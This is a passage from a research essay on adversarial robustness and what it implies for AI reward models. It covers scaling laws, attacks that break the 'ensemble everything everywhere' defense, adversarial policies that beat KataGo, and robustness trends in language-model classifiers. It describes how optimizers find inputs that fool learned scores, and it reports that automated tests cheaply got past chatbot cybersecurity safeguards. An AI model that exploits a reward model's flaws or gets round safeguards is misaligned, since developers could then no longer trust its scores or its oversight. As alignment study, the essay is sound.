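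Weak activations may contribute little on ordinary text, where they mostly cancel, but still give an attacker many small effects to combine. Their number may also grow with scale. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep active to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept active fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept active per token rose about twentyfold.

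A neuron can be clean and still represent a non-robust feature. For example, it might respond only to one faint texture that predicts "cat", but an attacker could add that texture to an image of a dog.

### What each account predicts for a reward model

If non-robust features are the cause, a reward model will score answers higher for any cue that predicts raters' choices. If raters pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry formula learns to add ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to the longer answer's score, which makes its predictions more accurate. An answer with ten independent cues of this size gains about 4.1 points, so the model predicts that raters will prefer it to an equally good answer without them 98% of the time. This is rater error if raters would prefer it that often, and imitation error if they would recognize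 that the answer is no better.

Better data could remove such a cue. If developers train the model on comparisons where length doesn't predict which answer wins, the bonus for length disappears. But whether a feature is robust depends on what the attacker can change. Length is robust if the attacker can replace only three words, but not if the attacker can write the whole answer. A language model that learns to maximize a reward score can write anything, so better data would have to deal with every cue that a bad answer can also have, since each is a possible weakness.

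The superposition account predicts a different kind of failure. A reward model's final state holds information about grammar, programming, history and much else, and the model computes the score along one direction in that state. If unrelated features overlap slightly with that direction, a strange combination of them could raise the score even though no rater rewarded anything like it. The high score of the gibberish that beat GPT-5's story looks more like a result of this overlap than of a cue that raters favor, though a quirk of the kind Nakkiran found could also produce it. Cleaning the comparison data wouldn't remove the overlap, and some would remain at any finite width as long as the model stored more features than it had dimensions.

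A finite reward model may still be able to avoid giving top scores to bad text. The attacks on the toy network vanished once it had one dimension per class, and adversarial training reduced interference without adding any dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then didn't affect that class's inputs. Training might protect the score's direction in the same way, even if the other features still overlapped. Nakkiran's quirks are even easier to avoid, since they rarely fooled a second network.

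On images, Ilyas and colleagues confirmed that changing only the training data can make a network much more robust, though they needed a robust network to make the data. The prediction about width held in the toy network, but widening the last layer of the vision transformers added little robustness. None of these experiments used a reward model. Researchers could distinguish the two accounts in reward models by training the same model with and without a misleading cue in its comparisons, then training models of several widths on identical data. Testing whether attacks transfer between reward models would be less informative because, under both accounts, attacks should transfer when the models learn from similar data.

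## 2018 to 2026: does scale make vision models as robust as people?

Fragility that comes from data, training or a crowded network might disappear as models get larger and train on more examples. Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in 2018, in an exchange that *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error, to contain "weird squiggles". A squiggle is an input that looks typical of the training data but gets an answer nobody intended. He thought that no amount of computing power our universe could supply would remove the squiggles on its own. He also did not expect there to be a competitive training method without squiggles "findable by powerful intelligence" by the time people were trying to build artificial general intelligence.

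Christiano guessed that a network needs more capacity, and so more data, to correctly classify every slightly altered image than to classify most of them. He thought adversarial training would probably produce a robust network given enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

If Christiano is right, accuracy under attack should rise with network size and data until the only images that fool the network are ones whose correct label is unclear. Yudkowsky's view implies that a strong enough search should keep succeeding against every network anyone can afford to train. An increase in accuracy under attack from 45% to 75% fits Christiano's prediction but doesn't settle the disagreement, because a planner that needs only one flaw can still find one.

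The two also worried about different failures. Christiano thought developers could handle ordinary mistakes on strange inputs by continuing to train the model on the ones their system produces. He saw rare mistakes that nobody could undo as the harder problem. He hoped a model could avoid those without matching human judgment exactly, by keeping a wide margin around anything disastrous. Such a reward model might underrate many good answers, but it would never give a terrible one a top score.

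### What robustness should cost

Christiano's guess has some support in theory. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two bell-curve classes, where robustness takes many more examples than accuracy does. Suppose an input has 10,000 coordinates. Each has a standard deviation of 5 and averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, but the learner doesn't know which class has which average. The learner can use one labelled example as its weights. Each coordinate of a new input gives only weak evidence of the class, but when all 10,000 are added up the noise mostly cancels, so this classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

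Most of each weight is noise from that single example, though, and an attacker can exploit it. Shifting every coordinate by 0.3 in the worst direction reduces accuracy to about 20%. If the learner averages ten examples instead, the weights contain much less noise and the same attack almost never works. Schmidt and colleagues proved that every training method needs extra examples to be robust on tasks like this, and that the number needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of coordinates. But they also described a task where every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier for that task can round the altered values back to the originals, so robustness takes no extra data.

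Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a related result about network size in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. A network can usually memorize n training labels with about n weights. To memorize them smoothly, so that small changes to the input can't cause large changes in the output, it needs about n × d weights, where d is the number of input dimensions. With only p weights, its steepest slope is at least on the order of

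$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. A network with 1.5 million weights has a minimum steepness ten times that of one with 154 million.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. If the inputs are concentrated, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can barely fit random errors in the training labels. Ignoring constants, the chance that a given smooth function fits those errors is about exp(−nd). A network with p weights can represent about exp(p) noticeably different functions. One of them is likely to fit the errors only if p is at least about nd.

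The law gives a minimum number of weights, and a network that exceeds it can still be steep. It also applies only to networks that fit the noise in their labels, and it depends on the inputs being concentrated, which photographs may not be. Bubeck and Sellke suggest that the relevant d for real images may be the number of directions in which they really vary, which is much smaller than the number of pixels.

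### What scale has bought so far

The usual form of adversarial training runs an attack inside every training step. For a network f with weights θ, an image x with the label y, and a penalty L for wrong answers, it looks for the weights that achieve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right]$$

Here δ is a change within the permitted limit, which on CIFAR-10 is usually eight brightness levels per pixel value. The inner search typically takes ten steps. Each step moves every value in the direction that raises the penalty, then pulls back any change that exceeds the limit. A round of this training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

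Researchers compare the resulting networks on the RobustBench leaderboard. It counts an image as correct only if the network still labels it correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years.

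To find out how much of this came from computing power, they trained 320 networks of different sizes and with different training methods. The best accuracy at each level of compute was proportional to compute raised to the power 0.01. On that curve, ten times the compute raises an accuracy of 70% to only 71.6%, and going from 71% to 90% takes about twenty billion times the compute. The last figure is very uncertain, because an exponent that rounds to 0.01 could imply anything from 10^7 to 10^21 times the compute, and the runs covered only about a hundredfold range. The curve also can't hold indefinitely, because it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%.

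Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a formula with a ceiling. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, made by image generators of varying quality. With perfectly realistic training images, their fitted law for the penalty is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

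N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink toward zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues found that E is well above zero and corresponds to about 90% accuracy under attack.

The law was useful for planning because it implied that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their datasets. A network with 79 million weights beat an earlier leader with 267 million by about one percentage point, using the same amount of computation for training. A larger run on 500 million images then set a record of 73.71%. But by the same law, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The largest runs in the study used a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates about a billionfold beyond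 the experiments, and it applies to one family of networks.

Other designs may do somewhat better. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with 50 million generated images. Their smaller model reached 71.31% accuracy under attack. Tripling its training time raised this to 72.52%, and a larger model trained five times as long as the original reached 74.97%. Scale helped here too, but a gain of less than four points took several times the compute.

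The leaderboard record is slightly higher. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the newest from 2024. The best classified 93.6% of ordinary images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. It combines Bartoldson's record network with a technique from *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024) that suppresses small variations of the network's internal features around their average. The technique needs no large new training run, and it improved robustness about as much as multiplying compute many times over would have on either scaling curve.

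Robust networks also remain worse at classifying unaltered images. This matters because Yudkowsky's prediction was about competitive methods. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right 99.5% of the time. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, the average gap was 17.5 points.

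So far, accuracy under attack has risen with size and data, as Christiano expected, but so slowly that relying on size and data alone looks impractical. None of this work provides the kind of guarantee needed against a planner searching for a single flaw, since even a network at the predicted ceiling would fail on a tenth of the images.

### Would people do better on the same images?

A ceiling of 90% would be consistent with Christiano's prediction if the remaining tenth of the images had no clear label. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by having three members of their own team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the record network. They averaged about 64% correct, some 25 points lower than on the same images before the attack. If people would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would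 be 90.46%, which almost matches the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had removed any clear sign of the original object or had produced a recognizable object of another class. For 39% of these, most of the human viewers made the same mistake as the network. One attacked picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to people either. Counting such images against the network makes its performance look further from that of humans than it is.

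Excluding them raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at 17 points. The match with the ceiling may also be partly a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, not the viewers, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people resist attacks aimed at them. Attacking a more robust network would also produce different images, on which people might do better or worse.

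### Training on images from the web

CIFAR-10 is tiny by current standards. Some developers have run adversarial training on web-scale collections of captioned images, using the method behind CLIP, a widely used image encoder. CLIP is trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, and a language model can use the picture's list to produce text about it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) connected several encoders to the same language model. They attacked the images with full knowledge of the system, changing each pixel's color values by up to eight brightness steps.

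The table gives average results for captioning images and for answering questions about them. The caption score measures overlap with captions written by people and can exceed 100.

| Image encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, strongest attack | Answers, no attack | Answers, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP with later adversarial training, kept close to its original outputs | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
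| Web-scale adversarial training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with adversarial training of the connected language model | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

The web-scale encoder lost little ordinary performance, so robustness does not always require the large loss of accuracy seen on CIFAR-10. The strongest attack still cut the encoder's caption score by more than half. A larger encoder of the same kind raised the score under that attack only from 41.6 to 44.2.

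The type of training data seems to have mattered more than size. An encoder with adversarial training only on ImageNet's labelled photographs scored 7.3 on captions under the same attack, although it was also a smaller network. Malik and colleagues also found that adversarial training can't make a system robust if its vision encoder isn't. When they applied it to the language model connected to standard CLIP, the caption score without an attack fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under the strongest attack was zero.

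Malik and colleagues had more success adding random noise to each image before the model processes it, which requires no training. This raised the standard system's performance under attack from nearly zero to a level comparable to that of the robust encoders, even when the attacker averaged over many samples of the noise. But they caution that it doesn't protect against attackers who know the whole system and adapt to it.

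### A defense that looked human

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defense by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, also used random noise and drew on ideas from biological vision. It shows a network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with noise and other random changes. Several internal layers each predict the image's class. The method rescales their scores so that no layer or class dominates, then gives each class its third-highest score among the layers, so an attacker has to mislead several layers at once.

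Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their network, without adversarial training, was 72% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% accurate on CIFAR-100. Another result seemed to show that the network had learned to see somewhat as people do. When they started from a blank image and altered it to raise the network's score for "cat", with no limit on the size of the change, the image developed visible catlike features. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something that looks like noise.

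Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) tested the defense with an adaptive attack in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. They first used the published code to confirm accuracies of 61.8% and 47.9% under AutoAttack, then looked at why AutoAttack failed so often. The randomness and the third-highest rule made the network's output so jagged that its slope at any point was a poor guide to nearby errors. As a result, AutoAttack often missed adversarial images that did exist.

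To get around this, the researchers attacked an easier copy of the network, which averaged the layers' scores, and then used the resulting images against the real one. They also averaged the slope over many random draws. The table shows how accuracy on 100 CIFAR-10 test images fell as they added each improvement to the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
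| A standard attack with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| Adding the easier copy | 32.6% |
| Adding averages over the randomness | 27.5% |
| Adding more steps, more averaging and a different penalty | 11.3% |

Combining this with a second team's attack reduced accuracy to 10.9%, and to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. The figures here come from a corrected version of the evaluation. An earlier version reported even lower accuracy, but Fort found a bug that let the changes grow to ten times the permitted size.

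The attack used nothing new, and the researchers conclude that breaking a defense now mostly takes careful use of known techniques. They also conclude that features people can recognize in an attack don't prove that a defense is robust. They note that every defense of this kind except adversarial training has eventually been broken. The adversarially trained record holders have held up better, but their scores are also only upper limits, because stronger searches than AutoAttack are possible.

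A search with no size limit produced a catlike image, yet a search limited to changes of eight brightness steps fooled the network on most images. A planner that maximizes a learned score has no size limit, so it is more like the first search. By analogy, the nearness claim could hold for a reward model even if the existence claim failed. But one catlike image is weak evidence for that, because a better search might have found a meaningless image with a higher score.

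### Fooling people

Human vision is the usual evidence that a robust classifier is possible. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested its robustness in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They couldn't compute how small changes to an image would shift a person's judgment, so they designed changes that fooled ten networks at once and hoped these would also fool people. They also added a layer to the networks to imitate how the eye sees less detail away from the center of its gaze.

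The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by flashes of random patterns that interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The changes to the images were visible, shifting each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps. In the cat and dog sessions, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the attacked images than on the originals.

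Any visible disturbance might make people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues also tested the same pattern of changes turned upside down before it was added to the image. In the cat and dog sessions, 22 of 35 people did worse with the pattern the right way up than upside down. In another test, every available answer was wrong. For example, people had to label an airplane as a cat or a dog after the researchers had altered the image so that networks would classify it as a dog. People chose the attack's target label more often than chance.

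People with unlimited time were generally not fooled. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. People may be more robust when later stages of the visual system have time to send signals back to earlier ones. Or they may still be vulnerable to other images, which an attack designed on these networks can't find because the networks have no such feedback.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side and chose, for instance, which looked more like a cat. They picked the version that the attack had pushed toward "cat" slightly but reliably more than half the time, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two brightness steps. This effect is much weaker than a wrong label, because someone choosing the more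 catlike of two vase pictures still sees a vase in both.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They attacked adversarially trained networks instead of ordinary ones, and showed people the altered images for up to 0.8 seconds. The changes had a length of up to 30, while two typical ImageNet photographs are about 130 apart. On 224 × 224-pixel images, a length of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 brightness steps, which is about two and a half times the most an eight-step limit would allow.

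These changes often made people see a different animal or object, at rates close to those of the robust networks. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people, and changes aimed at ordinary networks had little effect. So small changes to an image can make people see something quite different, but researchers found such changes only once they had a network whose weaknesses were similar enough to ours.

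### Two meanings of "human-like"

A network could be human-like in how many attacks it resists or in which images fool it. Suppose two networks each mislabel 10 of the same 100 attacked images. The first makes the same mistakes as people, while the second mislabels 10 images that people find easy. The two networks are equally robust, but only the first shares human weaknesses.

The perception experiments are better evidence that people and networks share weaknesses than that they are equally robust. Gaziv and colleagues used attacks on robust networks to change what people saw, and Bartoldson's most deceptive images misled viewers in the same way as the network. But the record network misclassifies many attacked images that people classify correctly, which is why the 17-point gap remains.

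If a reward model shared its raters' weaknesses, it would have less imitation error but the same rater error. Any high-scoring bad answer an attacker found would then tend to persuade the raters too. The model would be closer to being as hard to fool as a person, but a person checking its highest-scoring answers would catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Cure or patch?

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), Davis took the human experiments as a clue that Christiano might be right and that the squiggles can be removed. One reason was that attacks change when they target robust networks. To make an adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits read a 9 as a 7 or a 4, an attack had to erase part of the 9's loop, which would change a person's answer too. Davis concluded that adversarial examples are probably mostly due to non-robust features and high-dimensional geometry, and that better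 and perhaps more resource-intensive methods can deal with them.

Davis called this an inexpert view and did not extend it to safety in general. A model that learns to score how good actions look can be right on almost all natural inputs and still be unsafe when an enormous search looks for the actions it scores highest.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, replied that adversarial training seems to treat symptoms. Dai thinks the underlying problem is that networks learn differently from people. Networks give too much weight to fine detail, and they answer confidently even when an object's details and overall shape suggest different labels. Adversarial training teaches them to ignore certain details but may not change how they learn.

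Others in the discussion thought scale was already making models rely less on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, one very large vision transformer classified images by shape 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A skeptic wondered whether size had caused this, since researchers had also been changing designs and training methods with that test in mind. A network that relies on shape still has adversarial examples, although they look less strange to us.

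Another participant doubted that image classification is a good guide to the judgments that matter. They argued that a tiny change to a business plan can decide whether the business succeeds, so the line between good and bad plans may be too intricate for any learned model to get right everywhere. The reply was that some function from plans to profits exists, however intricate, and that if a model is accurate on every normal plan but easy to fool with an artificial one, the flaw is in the model.

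Dai also objected to the method itself, because adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for every attacked input. On CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each value by up to eight steps, and researchers assume that the label stays the same. An AI system searching for the highest-valued state of the world has no such limit on what it may try, and there is no nearby labelled example to copy the answer from. Developers could ask people to judge the new inputs directly, but Dai expected this to be slow and costly because networks need so many examples. Dai was also uneasy about relying on the answers, because people's values may have adversarial examples too.

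## 2022 to 2026: superhuman Go programs and larger language models

Dai's objections to adversarial training are weaker in Go. The rules define every move an attacker may make and determine who has won, so nobody has to judge each new position. Go programs also rely on a learned value model, so attacks on them directly test the premise about value models.

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a network with two main outputs. One suggests moves, and the other is the value model. Both guide the search that KataGo runs before each move. Search is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

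There were good reasons to expect KataGo to be hard to fool. It plays far better than people, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. It also learned by playing against itself, so it always trained against an opponent that was trying to win.

### A weak player that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs solely to beat KataGo. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, and they had to win with legal moves.

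The first attacker used 0.13% as much training computation as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early. The researchers fixed this with a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using 14% of KataGo's training computation. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also works against KataGo without the patch, as the table shows.

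| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Human amateurs easily beat the attacker. It beats KataGo only because KataGo makes a blunder that an amateur would avoid.

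In the games KataGo lost, its value model typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until late in the game. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. Early on, the high estimate may have been right in the sense that KataGo would still have won with best play, but it was wrong once the ring could no longer escape. Since 99% is almost the top of the scale, the existence claim holds for this value model, and the attacker's success confirms the search claim. The experiment doesn't test the nearness claim, because the attacker needs a long series of moves to reach such a position.

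Other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the same attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player of the attacker's strength should never win. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people have since beaten several more programs the same way. Wang and colleagues also describe separate work by Timbers and colleagues, whose attacker won 65% of games at 800 visits against a private replica of AlphaZero, the program on which KataGo's design is based.

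### Three defenses against new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developer changed the program's training so that 0.08% of games started from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker almost never won, and it won none of 50 games when KataGo used just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the updated program, and the retrained attacker won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

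Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against attackers trained specifically to beat them. The first was KataGo's own defense after another year of training that included more attack positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo.

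The third defense used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that this might be why it misjudges large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program by self-play with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

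| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | A different kind of attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
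| KataGo after nine rounds | The same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defenses failed, though they made attacks harder. According to FAR AI's *Beyond the Board*, the ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained attacker beat the nine-round program at 512 visits after training with less than 5% as much computation as that program, but it had little success at 4,096 visits. The attacker from the last round did better at high visits and used 26% as much training computation as the program.

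Tseng and colleagues identify two gaps. The first is that defenses don't generalize well enough. After each round, KataGo could beat the attacker it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, but a new attacker could win by varying only the size of the ring or the stones inside it. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned a defense against each one without learning what they have in common.

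The other gap is a lack of diversity in training. A program that plays only against itself may never explore the positions it judges badly. The nine rounds were meant to add variety, but finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so KataGo trained against only a few. Since defending against a known attack takes little computation, Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. They also suggest training methods that use many different opponents.

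*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks trained on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. In tests based on 24 of the original attacker's games, the attack succeeded against the ordinary convolutional network 70.4% of the time. Self-play therefore can't be the only cause of the vulnerability, although this network is also a weaker player than the best versions of KataGo. The attack succeeded 23.9% of the time against the other network, which alternates convolutional and transformer layers. But Ju and colleagues tested it only with the existing attacker, and KataGo's earlier defenses had also done well on that test before new attackers beat them.

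### Larger language models

Go programs are narrow, so *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is useful for checking whether models with broader knowledge are harder to fool. It tested language models that had been turned into classifiers. The smallest had 7.6 million weights and the largest about 14 billion, which is still small by 2026 standards. The attacks added a short, usually meaningless string of text to an input that the model had classified correctly, and succeeded if the model then misclassified it.

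Two of the six classification tasks are similar to reward modeling. The classifier reads two conversations and must pick the one in which human raters found the assistant more helpful (in one task) or more harmless (in the other). No model reached 75% accuracy on either task, even without an attack. The other four tasks included detecting spam and deciding whether a film review was positive.

Size alone didn't reliably make models harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion weights. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion weights was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no difference. In a separate test, larger models refused harmful requests more robustly, but those models had already had safety training.

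Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds reduced it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more total computation because each example took more to process.

Larger models were also more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on attacks at the end of the text, they resisted most attacks placed nine-tenths of the way through, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted attacks placed at the start. The robustness generalized only to attacks similar to those used in training, much as it did in Go.

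### Does attack or defense get more from extra computation?

Howe and colleagues also plotted the computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate against the computation used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. If the slope were 1, doubling both would leave the success rate unchanged. The slope was below 1 for every model size they tested, so the attacker gains when both sides double their computation. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41%. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

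Earlier results from the same project were a little better for the defender. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, reported that the computation needed for an attack rose roughly in proportion to the computation used for defense, but the defense still took orders of magnitude more. This compares training a model once with attacking a single input, so the defense may still be worthwhile for a defender who faces a great many attacks, though it is less reassuring against an optimizer that needs only one success.

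As models grew, attackers needed more compute to overcome any given amount of adversarial training. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it. They are extrapolating from fixed attack methods on models of modest size, and a better attack could reduce the compute an attacker needs. As with the scaling laws for image classifiers, the trend favors robustness but doesn't show that anyone will have enough compute to make a model sufficiently robust.

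These experiments are mainly relevant to the nearness claim, because the errors found are only a few tokens away from ordinary text. In the tasks that compare two conversations, the attacks don't change the conversations, so the correct answer stays the same.

### More reasoning before each answer

Developers can also give a model more computation when it is in use, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Howe and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Zaremba and colleagues, *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, which suggests that this can reliably make language models more robust.

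KataGo's search is a comparable use of computation, with mixed results. Increasing search from 4,096 to ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many, lowered the original attacker's win rate only from 97% to 72%. But after nine rounds of adversarial training, eight times as much search lowered another attacker's win rate from 81% to 4%. The results probably differ because search uses the same value model to evaluate the positions it reaches. Search can correct a bad estimate if it reaches positions that the model evaluates correctly, and adversarial training may mean those positions are fewer moves away. A language model that reasons for longer also uses the same weights throughout, so it could repeat an error as well as correct one.

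Adam Gleave, FAR AI's chief executive, worked on both Go studies and on the study of language-model classifiers. He used to be fairly pessimistic about protecting AI systems against misuse but is now relatively optimistic, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He attributes the change to model reasoning, better monitoring of models, and the strong safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic have against help with weapons of mass destruction.

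FAR AI's automated tests could still get past the cybersecurity safeguards of the Gemini and Grok models for a few hundred dollars. The differences between companies suggest that robustness depends on the developer's effort as well as the model's capability. But these tests cover whole products, including their monitoring, so they can't isolate the effect of longer reasoning or show how robust a learned score is by itself.

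### Could a system ever count as unbroken?

In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, FAR AI inferred from this record that future machine learning systems will probably be exploitable too, unless somebody finds a new approach. It knew of no system that solved a non-trivial problem and had withstood a well-resourced attack. The vulnerable systems it cited include image classifiers, language models, robot controllers, programs that analyze networks of connections, and Go programs.

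The variety of these systems makes the pattern more convincing, and KataGo is the strongest case because the researchers picked it in advance as a hard target. But nearly all the examples are neural networks trained mainly to do well on typical inputs. They are also not a random sample, since a successful attack is easier to publish than a failed one. The record is therefore good evidence about networks built in the usual way, but much weaker evidence about methods that nobody has tried at scale. Wang and colleagues suggest that the training methods designed to make poker and Stratego programs hard to exploit might serve as defenses.

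More seriously, the argument leaves little room for a counterexample. The essay divides defenses into those that attackers have broken and those that no one has yet made a concerted effort to break. If a system survives an attack, a skeptic can always say that the attack wasn't well resourced or that the task was trivial.

Surviving an attack should count as some evidence that a system is robust. Suppose that 1% of systems are robust and that a serious attack breaks 90% of the others. A system that survives one such attack then has about a 9% chance of being robust, and after two independent attacks the chance is about 50%. But attacks are rarely independent. When one attacker stalled at a 4% win rate against the nine-round version of KataGo, that version might have looked nearly safe, yet a different attacker won 42% of games against it with 16 times as much search. To make survival informative,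 researchers would have to fix the budget and the measure of success beforehand, then let several teams try different methods.

A proof of robustness can be stronger evidence than a record of surviving attacks. Some defenses for image classifiers certify individual answers, guaranteeing that no change to the image below a certain size will alter the label. FAR AI's essay cites DensePure, which achieved 77.8% certified accuracy on ImageNet photographs for very small changes and 54.6% for changes three times as large. No later attack within those limits can overturn such a guarantee, but it doesn't cover larger changes.

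The essay also compares the situation with cryptography, where a similar inference from past failures would eventually have been wrong. For decades, experts broke one cipher after another, including a standard from 1975, but the standard adopted in 2001 has withstood intense scrutiny.

FAR AI's forecasts allow for a similar turn in machine learning. Its essay counts robustness as solved once nobody can exploit AI systems in practice to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers can still cause limited harm. FAR AI gave a 20% chance that this happens before transformative AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), 45% that it happens afterwards, and 35% that it never happens. The chance of an eventual solution is therefore 65%, so the essay doesn't support the premise that every possible model is exploitable. But the forecasts also imply an 80% chance that the solution won't arrive in time for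 the reward models and other helpers that developers use to align the first transformative systems.

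## Do the classifier proofs apply to reward models that score text?

A proof could show that every future model will fail, which a record of successful attacks can't do. The 2018 proofs cover every possible classifier, so they would also apply to reward models if text met their assumptions. The papers deal with images and artificial data, so applying the proofs to text is an inference, not a published result.

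Each proof needs a space of possible inputs, a distance between them, a distribution of ordinary inputs and a correct answer for each input. Images have fairly natural versions of all four, but text needs a substitute for each. For images, the space is a cube of pixel values, the distance is the size of the change between two images, the distribution is that of photographs, and a faint change doesn't alter the correct label.

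The proofs also need a yes-or-no outcome, whereas a reward model produces a number. Mahloujifar and colleagues' proof avoids this problem because it works for any event one chooses to call bad. For a reward model, the bad event can be an error, meaning a text that scores at least three points higher than it deserves.

### If tokens were independent

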